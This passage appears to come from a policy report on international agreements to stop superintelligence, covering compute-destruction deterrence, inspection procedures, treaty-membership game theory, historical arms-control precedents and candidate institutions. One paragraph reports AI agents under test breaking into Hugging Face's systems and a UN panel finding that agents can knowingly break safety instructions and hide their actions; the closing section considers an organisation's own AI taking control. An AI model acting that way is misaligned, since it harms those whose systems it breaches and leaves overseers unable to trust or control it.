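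Fear of retaliation would probably deter the attacker in many cases. A serious attack would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. An attack would be especially difficult for China, which has less ability to strike far from home and would be attacking the source of many of its own chips. Delaney expects the American public to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and China could make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit its own AI. But American leaders might see any concession as weakness.

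MAIM therefore seems more likely to produce hacking and minor sabotage than a lasting barrier to superintelligence. A delay of a year or two would be valuable if the states used it to reach an agreement, but an attack would make the victim less trusting and more likely to move its project underground.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, the two states agree beforehand that each may destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to solve a problem the plan creates, because both countries keep building data centres while they hold AI progress back. Forethought calculates from the project's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033. If the agreement then collapsed, AI-driven research could go 25 times as fast, making a year's progress in about two weeks.

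In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes two ways to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The first is to make American chips stop working unless they regularly receive a code from China, and Chinese chips unless they receive one from the United States. The second is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would wreck the chips before they left. Kokotajlo would use both methods because the code system might have a hidden flaw. If Canada or Mongolia refused, other countries might host the sites in return for money or a share of the data centres.

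Each country would also keep an agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan by a member of the project. The stocks would be fairly small and roughly match the balance before the agreement, so the destruction would leave both countries near where they started.

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to be so expensive that no state would do it over a tariff. Lesser disputes would lead to diplomatic pressure and trade restrictions. But the expense might also deter a state from destroying data centres over a real violation. Kokotajlo accepts that a future American president could announce that superintelligence was now safe and go ahead with building it, and that other countries might decide the president was probably right and leave the data centres alone.

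Forethought points out that the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would also deter states from attacking a country that broke the agreement. That country could copy its new models and algorithms to another site before an attack began. To prevent it from rebuilding quickly, the attackers would have to destroy its chip factories and robots too, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

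The cold-storage stocks make punishment particularly unattractive for China. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute and China has 20%, but their shares of cold storage are 80% and 8%. By punishing an American violation, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Punishment would be harder still if Europe became a third AI power and split its data centres between sites near the United States and sites near China, because neither country could then stop a European project without the other's help.

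### First strikes and false alarms

Friedman objects that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, they would be both valuable and vulnerable, so a state might rush to use, seize or destroy them before its rival acted, even over a false alarm. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. A government could also trigger the data centres' destruction for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on AI than its rival's.

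*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the best reply, which is that a state that tried to seize its rival's data centres would capture only wrecked chips, and both countries would fall back on their cold-storage stocks. Putting each country's data centres near its rival makes this outcome more likely. If the sites were easier to defend, the two countries might fight over them, or one might capture them intact.

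A state would not retaliate with its data centres, so destroying them would not protect the attacker's own. If China destroyed the American sites in Mongolia, the United States could still cut off the codes to China's chips and seize the sites in Canada. This corresponds to a π close to zero in the formula for a nuclear first strike.

That answers much of the first-strike objection, but not all of it. A country that would be relatively stronger after mutual destruction might still want to cause it, and a government that expected to lose its chips might first use them for a dangerous training run. False alarms also remain a problem. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. This would remove the doubt about whether a government would act, but people would lose their last chance to catch a mistake. Even with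 people in charge, the mechanism would need to be dependable, because the agreement might fail. The defence of Plan A cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that it would collapse or seriously deteriorate within ten years.

### A worked case of an ambiguous finding

Suppose both states can disable each other's data centres. At one Chinese site, repeated calculations give the wrong answer. The American government thinks there is a 25% chance that China is hiding a forbidden training run and a 75% chance that the equipment is faulty. A hidden run would do the United States 50 units of harm. Disabling all of China's new data centres would stop it, but China would respond in kind, doing the United States 8 units of harm.

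Without an agreed procedure, ignoring the finding has an expected loss of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. The United States therefore does better to disable the data centres, even though China is probably innocent.

An innocent China could try to prevent this by showing American engineers a few rooms. Suppose such a visit would reveal a real violation only 30% of the time. If the engineers found nothing, the estimated probability of cheating would fall from 25% to 19%, which is still above the 16% at which disabling the data centres becomes worthwhile. China would reveal some of its secrets and still lose its data centres, so it would refuse the visit.

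Now suppose the two states had already agreed on these steps:

1. The operator switches off the disputed site within a day, under the inspectors' supervision.
2. Engineers from both countries examine it for up to 14 days.
3. If they find a violation, or China refuses to let them in, the site stays closed and China receives no new chips for a year. China may not retaliate.
4. If they find nothing, the site reopens and the United States pays for the lost time.

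Suppose this examination would reveal a real violation 90% of the time, and that imposing the penalty would mean a loss of 2 for the United States. Its expected loss is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 2 from penalties plus 0.25 × 0.1 × 50 from violations that the engineers miss, or 1.7, before the cost of the examination and any compensation. This is far less than 8, so the United States waits. If the engineers find nothing, the probability of cheating falls to about 3%, and the United States has no reason to disable anything.

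If China is innocent, it now prefers to let the engineers in, because it will probably lose only two weeks' work at one site. If it is cheating, cooperating carries a 90% chance of the penalty, and refusing makes the penalty certain. Either way, the training run at that site has stopped.

The procedure works only if the site's machines are switched off before the examination starts. In Forethought's scenario for 2033, two weeks would be enough for a year's progress, so engineers who left the machines running could finish too late. The procedure would not work for an undeclared building, because inspectors cannot switch off chips they have not found. For those cases, the states would need to agree on a deadline of hours or days for letting inspectors in, and on a penalty for missing it.

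## Getting other states to join and stay

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of today's frontier AI, but other countries could still undo it. A third state might build the systems the two had given up, or allow a forbidden project in its territory. The two countries also need help from the states that supply the chip industry. Persuading other states to join is difficult because a state outside the agreement gets much of the safety without giving anything up.

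### How outsiders could undo a two-power deal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, describes several ways states outside the agreement could cause trouble. Besides building superintelligence itself, an outside state could host research that a member had secretly moved abroad, or hire researchers whom the ban had put out of work. Its companies could undercut members' companies by skipping safety work, which would give members' companies a reason to lobby against the agreement. Even a harmless outsider adds to the cost of monitoring.

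The agreement most needs to include the places that supply AI chips. A ban on selling chips to outsiders will not work if ASML sells them chipmaking machines or South Korean companies sell them memory. Taiwan's TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging these chips require, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would probably object to its signing. The United States could influence Taiwan's factories without its signature. US export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

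States that host data centres matter too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to smaller or unknown owners that Epoch AI does not place in China.

Some countries may also become serious developers later. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Japan, a project called Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep only 16 H100s unmonitored.

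### How many states a treaty can hold

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how many states will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. In the model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to hold back, and each outsider chooses for itself. Barrett assumes that members keep their word, which leaves only the problem of getting states to join.

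Suppose there are ten equal states. Each state that holds back lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. If k states join an agreement to hold back, each member gets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3k. If all ten join, each gets 2. Three members would each lose 0.1, so a group that small would agree to do nothing. Four members would each gain 0.2, so a group needs at least four members to benefit from restraint.

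None of the four members wants to leave, because the other three would then give up and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth state would get 0.5 by joining and 1.2 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members. The ten states together get 8 of the 20 they could have had.

If a state gives up c by holding back, and every state, including itself, gains b, the treaty attracts the smallest whole number of members above c/b. Barrett therefore finds that treaties attract the fewest members when cooperation would do the most good. If c is 1 and b is 0.12, nine of the ten states join, but full cooperation would be worth just 2 in total. If b is 0.6, full cooperation would be worth 50, but only two states join. Two states can always sustain full cooperation in this model when there are no others, so a deal that works for the United States and China may still fail in a larger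 group.

A penalty on outsiders can solve the problem. In the main example, once four members are holding back, any other state that joins ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had stayed out. A penalty of 0.8 on outsiders is larger than that loss, so it makes joining the better choice at every size:

| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from staying out with the penalty |
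|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If the penalty is lost trade, its size depends on how many members impose it. Suppose an outsider loses 0.2 for each member that restricts trade with it. Four members then impose a penalty of exactly 0.8, and everyone else joins. But trade restrictions also hurt the members, especially if outsiders retaliate. If a member loses 0.1 for every outsider it cuts off, each of the four founders loses 0.6 and ends up with −0.4. Another state now gains by joining only if at least six others have joined. The founders can avoid this problem by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when it has seven members. The remaining three states then prefer to join, and once they do, nobody has to restrict trade.

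In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested a similar rule in laboratory games. Groups used trade penalties more often when one player's vote was enough to start them than when a large enough majority was needed. But groups under the majority rule were more likely to get everyone to cooperate, and they did better overall.

AI differs from Barrett's model in two ways if one uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone. First, a single capable outsider could destroy the benefit of all the others' restraint, so one such state that dismissed the danger could ruin the agreement. Second, a state that understood the danger could not expect to race and stay safe, so it might join without any penalty for staying out.

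The model also assumes that everyone can see what each state does. Barrett concludes that a treaty that deters states from staying out will also deter cheating without further measures, because the worst a cheat can do is act like an outsider. With AI, a member could race in secret and avoid the penalty for staying out, so the agreement still needs inspections.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can get nearly every country to join. It bans trade between members and outsiders in CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals, and in products that contain them. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Outsiders could believe the threat because members had a reason to carry it out, since production would otherwise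 have moved to countries outside the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries easier limits at first but required them to reach the same end point as rich ones. Since 1990, rich countries have covered poorer countries' costs through the Multilateral Fund, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), argues that these payments made the threat of trade restrictions fair, since some countries might otherwise have been penalized for refusing a treaty that did little for them. The threat also helped with compliance. When Russia looked likely to miss its obligations, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and this worked.

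The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty for outsiders, and the United States never joined. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But it could insist on a looser target for that period before agreeing to take part.

An import ban on outsiders' AI services would work much like the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions, because it would protect members' companies from rivals that skipped safety work. A ban on selling chips to outsiders would be less believable, since members' own companies would lose the sales. Goods designed with a forbidden AI model would also be hard to penalise. The Montreal Protocol had the same problem with goods that were made with CFCs but contained none. It was originally meant to restrict them, but experts found this unworkable.

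Ozone was also an easier problem. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes, and each industrial country would have gained from banning CFCs even if no other country did. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and a government that expects to dominate the world with it will not give it up to protect its trade.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between states that have a dangerous technology and states that agree to do without it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they can use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and get help doing so. Nearly every country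 accepted the bargain, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but they still have their weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the other states can no longer make disarmament a condition of renewing it. A state that gives up frontier AI should therefore ask for benefits that arrive every year, because a promise about the distant future may be worth little.

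Scher and colleagues' proposal would restrict the leading states more than the nuclear treaty does, because its ceiling on training would apply to the United States and China too. This would partly address the complaint about unequal treatment, although both countries would still have better models and more chips than anyone else.

AI also differs from nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb, but the same AI model may be able to design both a medicine and a poison. A state can also copy a model's weights far more easily than it can build a warhead. The reward for joining is also easier to withdraw. A supplier of remote computing can cut off a customer in minutes, while a country with its own reactor can keep running it for a while after a quarrel with the supplier. This gives the computing customer equally strong reasons to comply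 and to worry about the supplier.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an AI agreement to a defensive military alliance, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison is useful for thinking about the founding states, but only if their governments already see AI as such a threat.

### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI argues that an agreement against superintelligence could work without worldwide membership if it included the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. They would also move their chips into monitored data centres so outsiders could not rent them for a forbidden project. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

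Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. An outsider that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

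A state that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's data centres for approved uses. Richer members would also help poorer ones pay for monitoring, which is expensive for a small economy. Access to the data centres becomes more valuable when the chip ban works, because states then have few other places to get computing power. It also encourages members to stay, since a state that left would lose its access and take no chips with it.

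The plan is weaker against better algorithms. MIRI expects that an outsider with little compute would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. However, even at the slow end of the estimates of algorithmic progress, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute needed to train today's best models could train equally capable ones in a little over four years. A working ban on research would slow that progress.

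*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also argues that chip controls only buy time. It recommends that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if providers can prove the services meet safety standards, for example with secure records of which model did the work. Better algorithms would not weaken the penalty of exclusion from these markets, but exclusion would have little effect on a military project with nothing to sell.

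A coalition of chip suppliers already partly exists, but the United States organised it partly to compete with China. Brookings counts 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports a further agreement in November to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China. China is unlikely to let such a group enforce an agreement against it. To turn these arrangements into the coalition MIRI wants, the United States would have to admit China as an equal founder and probably relax some of its export controls.

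### What middle powers could demand

Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states, have wealth and technology but cannot match the United States or China in AI. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes how relying on American or Chinese AI lets the supplier steal their data, restrict their access or charge unfair prices, while avoiding it may leave them behind economically and militarily.

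The danger of dependence became clear in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

A two-power agreement could make the dilemma worse by also preventing middle powers from building their own frontier AI. These states may have little say in the agreement. After the September summit between Trump and Xi, García Herrero (2026) objected in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation".

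Each power also wants allies for its own projects. According to Brookings, the US State Department drafted a letter telling countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also signed Pax Silica. But the wording is broad enough to cover an independent group of middle powers.

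Middle powers have something to bargain with. In an interview recorded in June 2026, the policy analyst Anton Leicht pointed to the chipmaking machines they supply and the factories and medical trials that would turn AI's discoveries into products. An essay from Forethought advises them to use as leverage the United States' need for their help to beat China. That leverage would shrink if the United States and China stopped racing, so middle powers should try to settle their terms before the two reach a deal. Brookings warns that openly threatening to withhold supplies would invite a confrontation, and the United States could respond by restricting their access to chips or weakening security ties.

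| States | Why the agreement needs them | What they would give up | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | They control supplies that outsiders cannot easily replace | Sales of chips and equipment | Compensation and guarantees of their security |
| States with large data centres | A banned project could move there | Some business and secrecy | The right to host approved computing |
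| Japan and the European Union | They could build frontier AI later | The chance to catch up | Reliable access to the best models and a vote on the limits |
| Poorer states | They could host hidden projects, and their trade strengthens the penalties | Some future growth in AI | Supervised compute and help with costs |

Middle powers could also start an agreement without the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict AI trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research with penalties as severe as complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack. As more states joined, staying out would hurt a state more, until the United States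 and China preferred to join too.

The European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea together have enough economic output to meet this condition but less than half the population it requires, so they would need India or several other populous countries. It is also far from clear that 20% is enough to make the next state want to join. The United States could press members one at a time to leave, and a government that expected superintelligence soon might accept almost any temporary loss of trade.

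### Sharing the benefits with poorer states

Poorer states can already choose between offers. In June 2026, China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and free AI for developing countries, while the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Poorer states can also download Chinese models, so supervised access to a slightly better model may not be enough to make them join. An agreement would have to offer what a download does not include, such as hardware, electricity and trained staff.

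*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects proposals to reward members with places in joint laboratories, shared AI resources or better trade terms. It cites Dennis and others, who suggest that sharing could also appeal to the leading states by bringing them customers. Those customers would make the offer cheaper to sustain, but sharing could also increase the dependence that other states fear. One safeguard would be to let suppliers suspend a member's access only after a finding that it had broken the agreement, not over an unrelated trade dispute.

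A fund to help other states join and stay in an agreement need not be large compared with spending on AI. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The Montreal Protocol's fund had received $2.27 billion by 2007, about 0.3% of that amount, although an AI fund might well need to be much bigger.

Payments alone would not keep the agreement stable, however. In the ten-state example without penalties, the four members could each pay a fifth state 0.175 to join, which would exactly cover the 0.7 it loses by joining. Each founder's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.325. But any founder could then leave and get 1.2, since the four remaining states would still find it worthwhile to hold back. Barrett likewise found that payments by themselves have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. The rich states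 that finance an AI agreement therefore also need a reason to stay in it.

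## Choosing an institution to run it

Somebody has to keep the limits up to date, send inspectors, judge what they find and pay out the money that helps poorer states take part. These jobs call for such different qualities that dividing them among several bodies would probably work better than giving them all to one new organisation.

### The jobs and what each requires

| Job | What the body needs most |
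|---|---|
| Assess the science | Independent experts from many countries |
| Set the rules | The consent of the states that have to obey them |
| Inspect | Access, technical skill and very few people who learn the secrets |
| Judge violations | Speed, and findings that both sides accept |
| Hold compute or models | Physical security, and outsiders who can stop it |

A large membership makes a scientific body more credible, but it makes an inspectorate less secure. If each government that sees the inspectors' findings has a 5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with two governments and 86% with 38.

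Some jobs also interfere with each other. If a scientific panel's findings automatically triggered a ban, governments would fight harder over who sat on the panel. If the inspectors' employer also built AI systems, its managers would have a reason to overlook problems in their own work.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss how to respond. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the experts' warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by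 the time the evidence is clear.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work fairly quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 21 September, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so, the three conditions researchers had long associated with loss of control. It first blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

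Findings like these could change what states are willing to sign, because a government holds back only if it thinks the risk of disaster is high enough. Leaders in Beijing and Washington would also find it harder to dismiss a warning by experts from every region than one from their rival. But the panel could lose this advantage. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies wither if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

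Neither UN body can impose limits on anyone. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The panel could do the scientific work well, but the states will need other bodies for the rest.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, competes with Pax Silica for members. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the signatories, but not the United States. Iran, Vietnam,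 Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature approved the WAICO treaty on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to a Chinese report of a foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it.

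WAICO's members will match suppliers of AI with customers, train people in poorer countries, and coordinate technical standards and rules. Magliveras notes that the treaty limits this work to civilian AI. A writer on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, recommends that WAICO also monitor whether states comply with safety standards, but Magliveras does not list this among the functions in the signed treaty. WAICO's Council can create new subsidiary bodies, so members could perhaps add a technical one later. They would have to be careful about its funding, because the treaty lets WAICO accept money from companies if the Council approves.

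WAICO's voting rules are another reason to doubt that it could govern frontier AI. Members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes at a meeting that at least two-thirds of the members attend. With 38 members, a proposal needs 26 votes if everyone takes part, but only 18 if the minimum of 26 attend. No state has a veto, so the other members could outvote China, or the United States if it ever joined. Neither is likely to let 18 other countries decide what its leading AI companies may build.

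WAICO may still be useful for bringing in poorer states. At its launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A two-power agreement could use WAICO to deliver the training and supervised computing it promised poorer states, provided the United States did not treat membership as disloyalty.

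### An agency like the IAEA

Other proposals take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has no counterpart for AI. Since 1957 the IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has professional inspectors, a 35-member board that can decide by vote, and decades of experience with confidential information.

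Most of the IAEA's inspection powers apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian sites to open to the agency, and they keep it out of their weapons programmes. An AI agency that policed the United States and China would therefore do something the IAEA has never done.

The IAEA's record elsewhere is mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a site the agency regularly inspected. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. In 1993 it asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported this to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. Any of the Council's five permanent members,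 which include the United States and China, can veto a penalty.

An agency also takes time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. An AI agency that took as long would open in the middle of 2030 if governments began now. It would be more useful later, for checking the many other countries that might join an agreement, than at the start, for helping the two that matter most reach one.

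### Safety institutes, the G20 and a joint commission

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI systems. An international network of these institutes, formed in November 2024, had ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a pilot exercise in which the network used testing software from Britain and Singapore. The American and British institutes have also tested models together before release. The institutes have much of the expertise that inspectors would need, and some of their staff could train or advise an inspectorate. But they depend on companies' cooperation and have no authority over other countries. China would object to the network carrying out inspections, because the network would be judging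 Chinese companies without Chinese members.

The G20 brings together the largest economies, the European Union and the African Union, and it includes both powers and most of the important middle powers. Its leaders endorsed principles for AI in 2019. They could announce an agreement or press other states to join one, but the G20 has no permanent staff, inspectors or treaty, and it works by consensus. Its host has considerable influence over who takes part. The United States chairs it in 2026 and announced beforehand that it would not invite South Africa.

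That leaves a joint US-China commission, which could build on the two countries' 2026 dialogue. The United States and the Soviet Union created a similar commission in 1972 to handle questions about their arms control agreements. Officials met privately at least twice a year, so they could raise suspicions without accusing the other side in public. But neither side could overrule the other. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated their treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. An AI commission would need permanent staff and deadlines, because a secret project could be finished long before a six-year dispute ended.

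| Body | Members | Legal powers | Access to secret sites | Speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Advice and discussion | None | Weeks or months for a brief | There is no binding decision to block |
| Agency like the IAEA | Potentially every state | Inspection under a treaty | What each state accepts | Years to set up, then days or weeks | A state that refuses entry, and the permanent members over UN penalties |
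| WAICO | 38 founders, without the United States | Cooperation and standards for civilian AI | None | Annual plenary meetings | Just over a third of those voting |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founders, without China | None over other states | What companies and governments offer | Weeks or months for a test | Any institute, by declining to take part |
| G20 | 19 countries and two unions | Political declarations | None | Usually annual summits | Any member |
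| Joint US-China commission | Two | Whatever the two agree | What each grants the other | Hours or days, with permanent staff | Either country |

For the first agreement, the joint commission is the best candidate to set the rules, run inspections and handle disputes. It would expose secrets to the fewest people, and neither country could be outvoted by others. The commission cannot punish either member, but this matters less if the agreement lists penalties that each state may impose alone. The UN panel could supply the shared science, and an agency for other members could come later.

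### Why the plans for atomic energy failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. A committee led by the senior diplomat Dean Acheson and advisers led by the public official David Lilienthal had worked out the idea in March. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because work on nuclear power could also bring a state close to a bomb. So they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and own the plants that could produce bomb material, leaving less dangerous work to individual countries.

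This would have made violations easier to recognise. If only the authority could legally run a uranium enrichment plant, inspectors who found a national one would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants across different countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but the seizure would warn everyone else, and other countries would have plants on their own territory to fall back on.

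Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Violators would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then arrange controls, and that the veto remain. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

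Each side wanted an order of steps that would have left the other vulnerable. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and factories and halted its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then found a reason to stop, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than before. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

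States can reduce the risk of being cheated by exchanging concessions in small steps. Suppose each state loses 6 by making its full concession and gains 10 from the other's. Both gain 4 if they complete the exchange, but a state that makes its whole concession first loses 6 if its rival then makes none. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps and take turns, the state that goes first never has more than 0.6 at risk. The state that moves last still needs a reason to complete its final step, such as access to chips that each side renews every year. Otherwise it can keep what it has received and give nothing back for that step.

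Under an AI agreement, China might open a tenth of its large data centres to inspection while the United States opened a tenth of its own and allowed some additional chip sales. Both would then continue in stages. The last stage should limit future training and use rather than require the destruction of existing models, because nobody could verify that they had been destroyed.

The argument over the veto mattered less in practice than it seemed to. With or without a vote, the other powers could severely punish a great power that broke the rules only by going to war. Acheson thought Baruch's demand would achieve little except to guarantee a Soviet refusal. To Moscow, the final vote of ten to none showed why it needed a veto, since it would have lost any dispute decided by majority. Designers of an AI agreement should probably let both great powers keep a veto over new obligations, but not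 over inspections they have already accepted or the release of inspectors' findings.

Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb project, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech. Each government had good reason to think the other preferred the weapon to the agreement. A modern proposal could fail for the same reason, even with carefully ordered steps.

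### Building AI together

The Atomic Development Authority was meant to do the dangerous work itself as well as watch for violations. Several proposals apply this idea to AI. The most modest are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

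CERN's model of joint research suits frontier AI less well than particle physics. Countries can share a particle collider without fear that one of them will use it to dominate the others, but they would want to keep the most valuable results of a joint AI project secret. The United States and China can also pay for their own data centres, so sharing costs appeals mainly to middle powers. Joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, and that private companies are on track to overtake it.

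A laboratory that studied safety without trying to build the most capable systems would be easier to set up. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared research cluster, because safety experiments on the largest models need a lot of computing power. The cluster could also demonstrate verification equipment. It would give rivals experience of working together but would not stop them racing to build more capable systems elsewhere.

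The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy goes furthest. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources to concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites. The organisation would develop safe AI there, and members would share the resulting technologies. It would monitor all communication between its AI systems and the outside world. As the situation stabilised, states would get more compute back for approved uses. At first, the organisation would have strong executive powers, like the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which managed two industries for six countries, several of which had recently been at war with each other.

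Members would have several ways to stop the organisation. A large minority of states, perhaps 30%, could switch off its compute remotely or force a pause. If this failed, a state with the means could bomb its sites, which would be far from cities. The organisation could punish states that broke the rules by withdrawing their access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing.

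### Would such a body become too powerful?

An organisation with most of the world's frontier compute might eventually be able to overpower its members. Its directors, a group of employees, its host country or its own AI could try to take control. The European Coal and Steel Community could not have overpowered its members, because it had no army and they kept theirs.

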